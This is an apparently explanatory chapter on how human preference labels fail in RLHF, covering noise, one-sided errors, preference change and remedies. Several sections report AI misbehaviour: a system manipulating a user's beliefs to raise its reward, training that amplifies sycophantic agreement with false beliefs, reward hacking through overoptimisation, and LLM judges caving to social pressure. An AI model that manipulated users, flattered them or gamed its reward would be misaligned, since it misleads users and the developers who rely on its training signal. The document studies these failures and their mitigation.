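A shift from 0 to 0.18 isn't necessarily bad. The labeller may have been wrong at first, or may be happier with the new standard. A developer has to choose which version of the labeller to satisfy before deciding whether a model that satisfies the new standard is a success.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every step. In their model, the score also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ, so the same step can earn different scores from the same person at different times.

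In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now scores this at −100 per step. The Bob who believes the theories would score it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores zero and that the system shows him conspiracy theories for three steps in a row:

| Whose scores count | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before the influence | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
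| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Influence him |
| Bob after the influence | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Influence him |

Using the scores a person gave before the influence seems safest, but it can keep people from changing their minds. If Bob already believed the theories when the developer measured his preferences, the system would keep him believing them, even if he later began to doubt them. Measuring again might not help, because if Bob still believed the theories, he would ask for more of them.

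Satisfying a person's old preferences can also require a change that the person comes to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep him writing, however miserable he was.

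Scoring each step by the preferences the person has during that step respects what they want at the time. But an AI can still raise its total score by accepting an early loss that makes the person easier to please later, as happens with Bob by the third step. Carroll and colleagues compare this approach to recommender systems that learn from clicks, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

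People often understand a decision better after it is made, which is a reason to judge an AI system by their final preferences. But the system then isn't penalized for changing those preferences. If it can change someone so that they approve of what it did, their earlier objections don't count, even when the task has only one step.

Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF for chatbots to this last approach, because labellers judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has changed a labeller's views, the labeller judges it by the new views. But RLHF can also resemble the first approach, because a reward model that developers don't update preserves the preferences people had when they labelled the data.

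The researchers consider five other answers, and each has its own difficulty:

| Whose preferences should count | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person would have had at each moment if the AI system had done nothing | The system can't help the person develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, and it may still influence them in unwanted ways. |
| The person's preferences at each moment, but the system may not change how they develop | Almost any useful action might change them, so the system may be able to do very little. |
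| The person's preferences now, ignoring every later step | Some influence pays off immediately, as clickbait does, and the system can't plan ahead. |
| One set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still lead the person away from it, as in Derek's case. |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as if the system did nothing | The different sets may disagree so much that the only acceptable option is to do nothing. |

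The last option is Carroll and colleagues' proposal. It allows AI systems to influence people, but only when every version of the person would accept the result. In Bob's case, that rules out showing him the theories. Where several policies pass this test, the proposal picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general solution. They still think acceptable compromises are possible, because people regularly help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count. Their examples are simple and assume that the developer knows exactly how each person's preferences would change. A real developer would have to estimate these changes, probably from labels that the AI system may have influenced.

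### When a changed view is learning

Much of what AI systems teach people is worth learning. A labeller who thinks Jupiter has the most moons, and then learns from a chatbot that Saturn has more, will judge later answers better. The labeller can check this claim against evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot. For factual questions, a developer can therefore test whether labellers' unaided answers have become more accurate, as Glickman and Sharot did with the dots.

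Glickman and Sharot point out that if people believe an AI system is better than they are at a task, it is rational for them to learn from it, including from its biases. A labeller who picks up a chatbot's mistakes may therefore have judged its reliability sensibly from the evidence they had, rather than been lazy or gullible.

Questions of value have no answer key, and we can't tell from a change in preferences alone whether it was good. Carroll and colleagues note that Bob's example would feel different if the same numbers described another situation. Suppose an assistant introduces someone to difficult music that they dislike at first and later love. The scores before and after could be identical to Bob's, but most people would call this an education.

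It helps to ask whether the person would have reached the opposite view if the AI system had argued for it. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned assistants to the participants in their experiment, and participants' opinions moved towards whichever side their assistant favoured. Some may have learned true things about social media's benefits or harms, but the direction in which each group moved depended on the assignment, not on which side had the better case. Similarly, if a labeller prefers lists only because the chatbot they happened to use often wrote them, that preference depends on which chatbot they used and not on whether lists are better.

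It also matters whether the person knew about the influence and could resist it. A labeller who changes their mind after reading arguments on both sides can explain what convinced them, and can change it back if an argument turns out to be wrong. Someone who has absorbed a slant without noticing has no specific argument to re-examine. But awareness isn't enough, because people can knowingly accept a one-sided case when they can't find out what it omits.

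In reward modelling, the developer uses labellers' judgments to decide whether the model is good. If the model has changed those judgments, the labellers' approval is no longer independent evidence about the model, even if the change was an improvement. This doesn't mean labellers must keep the views they had before they first used a chatbot. Other things influenced those views too, and some of the views were probably mistaken.

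## How label errors pass through the reward model into behaviour

Random labelling errors mostly shrink the reward gap between two answers, but errors that consistently favour one kind of answer can give the worse answer the higher score. Policy training then makes that answer more common.

### Random flips and one-sided errors

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a random share e of the labels record the opposite of what the labeller preferred. The share of labels favouring A is then

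p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

The first term is the share of people who prefer A and are labelled correctly, and the second is the share who prefer B but are mislabelled as preferring A. If p is 0.75 and e is 0.2, the total share for A is 0.65, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. A still scores higher than B at any error rate below 50%, because such errors move A's share towards one half without crossing it.

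Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so this reward model does as well on correctly labelled test pairs as one fitted to perfect labels. If the test labels are flipped at the same rate as the training labels, the model agrees with only 65% of them instead of 75%, and a developer could mistake noise in the test labels for a fault in the model.

Strong preferences lose the most:

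| People who prefer A | Reward gap with perfect labels | Reward gap with 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Even if everyone preferred A, the gap could not exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The reward model therefore loses most of the difference between a mistake that 95% of people would reject and one that 99% would reject.

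Random flips also make each label less informative. To establish with the same confidence that most people prefer A, a developer needs about 3.4 times as many labels when 65% favour A as when 75% do. Developers may be able to collect that many for common requests, but if a rare kind of prompt has only a handful of labels, a few flips could put the wrong answer ahead.

One-sided errors can reverse the reward model's ranking of two answers, however many labels there are. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a correct answer, A, to a more confident but mistaken one, B, if they knew the facts. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would leave A with 56% of them and a reward gap of 0.24 in its favour. Now suppose B's supporters make no errors, but one in five of A's supporters misses B's mistake and chooses B. Only 12% of the labels are wrong, but A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% and the gap becomes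 −0.08, so B gets the higher score.

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, then with β at 0.1, ideal training on these labels makes B about 2.2 times as common as A. With perfect labels, A would be about 58 times as common as B.

Some real reward models do worse than guessing when a superficial feature favours the wrong answer. In RM-Bench, style favours the right answer in easy pairs, while hard pairs set a plain correct answer against a longer, better-formatted wrong one. *DynaCF* reports that a standard reward model built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 picked the right answer in 91.3% of easy pairs but only 41.3% of hard ones. Duan and colleagues report 76.4% and 33.6% for a standard model built on a small Gemma. Wrong labels could cause this, but a reward model can also overgeneralise from correct ones.

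### Corrupting labels on purpose

Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's comparison data. Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the original data and on each altered version. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

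Wu flipped some of the labels and measured the reward signal as the average margin by which a model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. According to fitted curves, this margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

As a rough check on these figures, the flip formula predicts that the gap for a 75–25 preference halves at about 23% flips, and the gap for a 95–5 preference at about 15%. No gap should need more than 25% flips to halve. The smaller model fits that range, but the larger one still kept half its signal above 25%. Its scores may not have reached their ideal values, since Wu trained each model for only one pass through the data. Wu suggests that greater capacity makes reward models more robust to bad labels, but two models with different designs can't establish a trend.

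Accuracy fell much more slowly than the margin. These are results for the smaller model:

| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs where the other answer now scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

At 10% corruption, the model reversed its ranking on 11.3% of the test pairs, but its accuracy hardly changed. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, nearly cancelling out. Retraining on the same labels would probably also reverse some rankings, because training is partly random. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss almost all of these changes. Statistical tests detected the 10% corruption, but they required several trained models, and the simpler tests also require a reward model known to be clean.

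As the flip formula predicts, the smaller model also lost confidence rather than learning the opposite preferences. The share of test pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero at 50% corruption, while the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins (the clear choices) in one test and the 30% with the smallest (the close ones) in another. Flipping the clear choices left the signal largely intact, but flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. After Wu flipped the close choices, the smaller model reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear ones.

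This is worrying because people are probably most likely to make mistakes on close calls. The result is also surprising, since a flipped label on a clear choice should contradict the strongest evidence in the data. Other researchers would need to repeat the test. It was also harsher than ordinary labelling because Wu flipped every label in the targeted group, which trains the model on the reverse of those preferences. Real labellers would get only some close calls wrong.

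Wu then used the reward models to choose between answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates, and each reward model selected the best from groups of up to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels scored every selection. Selecting with a model trained on those labels raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption, selection was effectively no better than picking an answer at random.

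Even the reward model trained on 50% flipped labels gave higher scores to its selections as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 32. A rising reward score is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

The reference is imperfect because it learned from labels on which Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of those labels were already noise, but the true share is hard to know because both mistakes and real disagreement lower agreement. If workers and researchers made random mistakes equally often and never truly disagreed, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. But if people split 75 to 25 on every pair of responses, two people who never made mistakes would still agree only 62.5% of the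 time.

Any existing errors add to the ones Wu introduced. If 12% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 10% would leave about 20% wrong. The reference also shares any systematic errors in Anthropic's labels, so this test can't measure the damage those errors do.

### How a tilt towards agreement grows in training

Labellers sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when training on labels with this bias makes a model more sycophantic.

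One test prompt comes from a user who thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise. Suppose the starting model agrees with this false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Suppose also that labellers prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons between the two kinds of answer. The fitted reward gap is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in favour of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues describe training by its optimisation strength, which is 1/β in the standard objective. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The policy starts out agreeing 30% of the time, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. At strength 1 the odds are 0.64, and the policy agrees 39% of the time. At strength 5 they are 3.25, and it agrees 76% of the time.

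The result depends heavily on which side of 50% the labels fall:

| Optimisation strength | 60% of labels favour agreement | 51% favour agreement | 40% favour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 31% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 34% | 5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 49% | under 0.1% |

Strength 20 corresponds to a β of 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in most of their training runs. At that strength, even a 51–49 tilt would raise agreement from 30% to 49% if training were ideal.

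The general result applies to any behaviour, and to answers with many different rewards. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be the optimisation strength. Ideal training changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(g, exp(s × r)) / Z

The covariance measures how closely agreement goes together with the exponential of the reward across the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of that exponential. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change equals

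q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where q is the starting rate, m₁ is the average of exp(s × r) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. In the example at strength 1, with a reward of zero for corrections, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or about 0.09, which is the rise from 30% to 39%.

The factor q(1 − q) is small when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. This effectively protects a model that is confident in its own knowledge, as Shapira and colleagues conclude, but only if training is weak enough. For example, if the starting model agrees 1% of the time and 60% of labels favour agreement, its rate of agreement rises to 7% at training strength 5 and 97% at strength 20.

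When optimisation is weak, the condition is much simpler, and agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This mean-gap condition links the policy's behaviour directly to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices correctly and there are enough labels, this average equals the mean reward gap.

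A majority for agreement doesn't always produce a positive reward gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the tenth wins only 1%. Agreement still wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so agreeing answers have the lower average reward. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices badly, the average log-odds and the fitted reward gap can even have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average is 0.316 and the gap is −0.066.

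Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers might favour agreement because an agreeing answer seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. If shared false beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, and using separate labellers should reduce it. Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture. It fits the Chatbot Arena data, in which users judging replies to their own messages favoured agreement even with invalid moral claims, but those data can't confirm it.

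### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added hints such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" to factual questions. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

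Corrections had a higher average reward than agreeing answers on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them, which is often enough to matter. The results were similar for all three reward models.

The researchers then sampled answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, sycophancy rose as they sampled more answers. On the other prompts it fell, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it, but this comparison covers only one before-and-after pair, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is.

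The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. Answers written under an instruction to support the user could sound warmer or more certain, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also fit the theory badly. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief. In another template, the user suggests the correct answer. If the figure includes prompts from that template, it partly reflects a reward for agreeing with users who are right.

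### A penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

λ = (1/s) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the muscle example, it is ln 1.5 at any optimisation strength. It exactly cancels the reward gap, so the policy keeps agreeing 30% of the time. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty does not affect how the policy chooses among different corrections, or among different agreeing answers.

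The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that is sycophantic at the start stays sycophantic. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief during training. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer lists only the facts that support the user, and the policy may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They prove their results but do not train a model with the correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selections less sycophantic.

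### Overoptimisation

Hard training can produce bad behaviour even when the reward model ranks most answers correctly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in a 2023 study that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell.

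A few rare answers can cause such a reversal. In a variation on the muscle example, suppose every correction has a reward of 1 and 98% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0. The other 2% have a reward of 3, perhaps because they use an impressive style that the reward model overrates. Agreeing answers average only 0.06, so weak training, at strength 1, reduces agreement from 30% to 18%. But at strength 3, the policy agrees 78% of the time, almost always by giving one of the overrated answers. These made up 0.6% of the starting model's output, so a test on typical answers could easily have missed them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar case with three possible answers, in which the least acceptable one is rare at first but has the highest reward.

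More recent work examines how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

in a simplified model. Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and a is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on K comes from how far the policy may move. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Even a perfect learner can only find the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve is not very far above the average.

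The developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Additional labels bring slowly diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million raises the limit set by the data by only about 39%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Random label noise lowers the gain they can guarantee but doesn't change how that gain grows. Their theory assumes that labels depend only on the true reward and random noise. It therefore doesn't cover cases where most labellers prefer confident errors, and collecting more of those labels would not make further optimisation safe.

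True quality does not always rise and then fall when answers are selected with an imperfect reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every score still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-N selection can't make them worse. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates the answers it scores highest.

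*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way when the policy moves far from its starting point.

Rubrics can fail in this way too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubric scores as the reward and used separate tests as the gold standard. In the medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Stopping the medical run at step 240 would have produced a better model, but a developer could not have known that from the rubric score, which was still rising.

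## Ways to check, correct or replace human labels

Developers can look for unreliable labels, allow for them during training, or use fewer human labels. Most of these remedies address only some of the requirements for stable, independent and informed judgment.

| Remedy | Demand it mainly serves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, reworded and reordered items | Stable | Mistakes that a labeller makes every time |
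| A random group that labels without AI help | Independent | AI influence from before the project |
| Training losses that allow for wrong labels | Stable | Errors that favour one kind of answer |
| AI feedback from written principles | Stable | Labels that come from another AI system |
| Rubrics | Stable, and informed if experts write them | Criteria that nobody thought to include |
| Automatic checks | All three, where a right answer exists | Tasks that no program can check |

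### Repeating, rewording and reordering items

The simplest check is to show labellers some of the same pairs again a few days later. If 60% of labels favour answer A, this can distinguish between two explanations: each labeller has a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60% of labellers always choose A and the rest never do. In the first case, labellers would repeat their choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while in the second they would always repeat it.

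Ghafouri and colleagues match different checks to different faults. Repeating items in separate sessions can expose non-attitudes, and rewording items without changing their meaning can expose constructed preferences. In their own small survey, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only in wording. Randomising the order can expose satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough without properly comparing the two responses.

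Suppose 75% of labellers prefer answer A, but one labeller in five always picks whichever answer comes first. A gets 80% of the labels when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The 20-point difference equals the share of labellers with this habit. If the order is random, A gets 70%, which is still below 75%, but the habit can no longer put the less preferred answer ahead.

These checks require extra labels. A project with 20,000 labels could repeat 400 pairs for 2% more work, enough to measure a repeat rate near 68% to within about five percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking small subsets like this because checking everything is expensive. They say nobody knows the minimum amount of checking that would noticeably improve the data. The checks have revealed problems in labels so far, but the effect of checking on a trained model is unknown.

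A labeller who never opens a link would pass all of these checks. To find out whether judgments are informed, developers need some items whose right answers they already know.

### A group that labels without AI help

Developers can measure how position affects labels by showing each pair of answers in random order, so that chance decides which comes first. They can measure the effect of an AI assistant in the same way, by choosing at random which labellers get it. Randomising by labeller is better than randomising by pair, because someone who has used the assistant may keep applying its standards when working without it.

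In this invented example, labellers compare answers that give a clear opinion with answers that list points for and against. Some labellers have an assistant that favours lists. Labellers with the assistant choose the list 70% of the time, and those without it do so 60% of the time. The assistant's estimated influence is 10 percentage points, which raises the fitted reward gap from 0.41 to 0.85. With 1,000 independent labels in each group, the margin of error is about four points. It is larger if a few people supply most of the labels, because each person's habits then count many times.

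The comparison shows how much the assistant changed the labels but not whether it improved them. Checking for improvement requires items with known answers, or some other standard that doesn't depend on the assistant.

The estimate also assumes that the unaided group shows what people would choose without AI influence. Suppose these labellers chose lists only 50% of the time before they began using chatbots. The total influence would be 20 points, but the comparison would still give 10, because the unaided group has already shifted by the other 10. If the unaided labellers drift to 70%, the estimate falls to zero, even though the total influence is still 20 points.

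Labellers in the unaided group can pick up an AI's standards for judging answers at home, from earlier projects or from the answers they judge, and some may secretly use a chatbot. Random assignment spreads this influence evenly between the groups but doesn't remove it. A developer can keep labels made before the assistant was introduced or recruit people who have hardly used AI. Such people are becoming harder to find, and they may differ from other users in other ways.

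### Training people to fit the formula

Researchers can also use random control groups to test changes to the labelling task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula the training algorithm assumes.

Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. They first learned the scoring rules, which took away 1 point for each move and gave 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose one route picks up a coin while heading away from the goal, and another heads straight for the goal without reaching it. The usual formula adds up the points within each route, so it ranks the first route higher. An alternative formula uses regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, and ranks the second route higher.

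The researchers tried showing people each route's total points or regret, teaching them to calculate one of these figures, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked about immediate outcomes and another about better decision-making. The experiment that showed people the figures had about 40 people in each group, and the other two had 9 or 10 per group.

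| Change | Did choices fit the intended formula better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | Yes, for both formulas | Yes, for both |
| Teaching the formula | Yes, for both | For regret, but not for total points |
| Teaching it, then changing to a new task | Only for total points | Yes, for both |
| Changing the question | Clearly only for total points | Yes, for both |

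The researchers judged the learned reward by how often it led to near-optimal driving. They compared results by inspecting curves and did not run a significance test. In a later version with random teleporting, a question meant to steer people towards one formula significantly moved them towards another.

The training in these experiments can count as better measurement because the researchers had taught everyone the true scoring rules and could compare the learned reward with them. But labels that fit a formula more closely did not always produce a better reward. People trained to judge by total points made choices that matched that formula better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the reward from such choices.

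Nobody knows the true reward behind a judgment about honesty or tact. If training labellers makes their choices fit the formula better, the training may have helped them express their values more clearly, or it may have taught them to ignore something they care about. A developer can't tell which happened from the improved fit alone.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express preferences, not what they value. Their lottery ticket example supports the idea that the question people are asked can affect their answers without changing their values, since winning is better than losing even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. But untrained people's preferences often fitted the regret formula fairly well, and in those cases developers could change the formula to suit people instead. The two formulas also differ mainly for sequences of actions, so these results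 don't transfer directly to choices between two chatbot answers.

### A loss that allows for wrong labels

Developers can also leave the labels alone and correct for errors during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability e of being flipped, whatever the answers are about. They replace the ordinary loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e)

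If e is 0.2, this equals 4/3 of the loss for the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss for the opposite one. Suppose the correct label says that A is better. There is an 80% chance that the dataset records A and a 20% chance that it records B. The average weight on the loss for A is then

0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1

and the average weight on the loss for B is

0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0

On average, the corrected loss therefore equals the loss that the developer would have calculated from correct labels. If the true split is 75–25 and random flips reduce it to 65–35, the corrected loss brings the reward gap from 0.62 back up to 1.10. In general, it turns a recorded share s into (s − e) / (1 − 2e).

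The method can't recover the information lost to wrong labels. In Chowdhury and colleagues' theory, the bound on the policy's estimation error is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. To keep the same bound as with error-free labels, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the bound is undefined.

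An older alternative, the conservative loss, adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. It prevents overconfidence but moves the 65–35 split further from the truth, to 59–41.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's comparisons after randomly flipping some of the preference labels. Policies trained with it did better than those trained with ordinary DPO or the conservative loss. This is evidence that the correction improves the trained model, but the added errors were of the kind the method assumes.

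This correction assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, but real errors may not be. In the earlier example of one-sided errors, 12% of the labels are wrong, and the correct answer gets 48% of the labels although 60% of informed people would prefer it. If the developer enters the true error rate of 12%, the correction lowers the correct answer's share to (0.48 − 0.12) / 0.76, or about 47%, when it should raise it to 60%.

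*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested length-dependent errors by flipping labels to favor shorter answers. Once 20% or more of the labels were flipped, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method held up better. It gives less weight to pairs if a small change in the model could reverse their ranking, and it doesn't require an assumed error rate.

Choosing e is also difficult. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, but agreement figures can't confirm this, because people can disagree without making mistakes. If 65% of people prefer A and nobody mislabels, setting e to 0.2 wrongly raises the estimated share to 75%. Chowdhury and colleagues tune e on held-out data, so their choice depends on the labels in that data.

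In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate probability for each pair that its label was flipped. They use the difference in length between the two answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the gap between the model's current scores. The length measure doesn't record which answer is longer, so it suits errors that happen because a pair is hard to read better than a habit of choosing the longer answer.

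Reward models can also help identify doubtful labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. In about a quarter of the pairs, the answer that the labeller had rejected received the higher average score. GPT-4's choice matched the human label in 16% of the most doubtful cases, compared with 96% of the clearest ones. The researchers report that softening or reversing doubtful labels improved the results of RLHF. But all ten models were trained on the same labels, so this method may miss errors that most labellers share and wrongly change labels from a minority who were right.

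### Keeping groups apart

Some disagreement between labellers needs no correction, and fitting a separate reward model to each group can preserve it. In the earlier example, 60% of users gain 1 unit from answer A and 40% gain 5 from answer B. A single reward model fitted to pooled labels from noisy labellers would score B only 0.24 higher than A. Separate models would score A higher by 1 for the majority and B higher by 5 for the minority. Averaging these gaps by group size gives 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 in favour of B, the true difference in average benefit.

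To do this, the developer has to know which people to group together and collect enough labels from each group. Grouping people by age or country may not help if they disagree for other reasons. Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give each group.

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number, and it doesn't need named groups. If an admissions chatbot's answer leaves out the Pell Grant, its average reward might be good while the lowest tenth of its rewards, representing students who need the money, is very low. A developer could then penalise answers that are very bad for some people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this approach to make reward models less vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their result applies to the reward models, not to chatbots trained with them.

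Both methods assume that the labels express preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues object that developers should check whether a person has stable preferences before fitting a reward model to that person's labels. Otherwise the model may closely fit random choices.

### AI feedback from written principles

A language model can produce preference labels from written principles. Developers give it a prompt, two answers and a principle such as "choose the answer that is less likely to cause harm", and record its choice as the label. They can then train a reward model on these labels or use the language model's scores as the reward. People still write the principles, choose the prompts and decide whether the labels are good enough.

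In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier comparison in which AI feedback cost a tenth as much as human feedback. They also tested how often language models agreed with existing human labels. GPT-4 matched 73.8% of labels for helpfulness when it scored each answer and 73.7% when it chose between two answers. For harmlessness, it matched 79.1% when scoring but only 55.6% when choosing, so the format of the question can greatly affect agreement.

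GPT-4 matches the helpfulness labels more often than Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed with each other, which was 63% of the time. The samples differ, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 predicts a worker's label better than another person does. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the labels in training, because they are public.

He and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers with reference answers. These are the shares of comparisons that the policies won:

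| Training method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| PPO with AI scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| The researchers' method with AI scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

Direct advantage regression samples several answers and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The results show that AI scores can train a strong policy, but PPO also used AI scores and did much worse, so much of the difference comes from the training method. The best policy's summaries were also about 56% longer than those from DPO. Language models supplied both the training signal and the final evaluation, so the large gains may partly reflect preferences that the models share.

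AI labels also need human checks. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI ratings. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Whether LLM judges hold to their choices

Wu tested whether LLM judges share people's tendency to accept as their own a choice they never made. Fifteen models from eight providers compared 200 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and explained their choices. Wu then continued each conversation in different ways.

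In the misattribution test, the next message thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Most models did far better than the human participants, who missed 91% of the swaps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models still had their first choice and explanation in the conversation, while the people could no longer see theirs.

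In the social-pressure test, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed pressure with misattribution for the other two. Some pairs were close enough that either choice was defensible, but the message gave no reason to switch.

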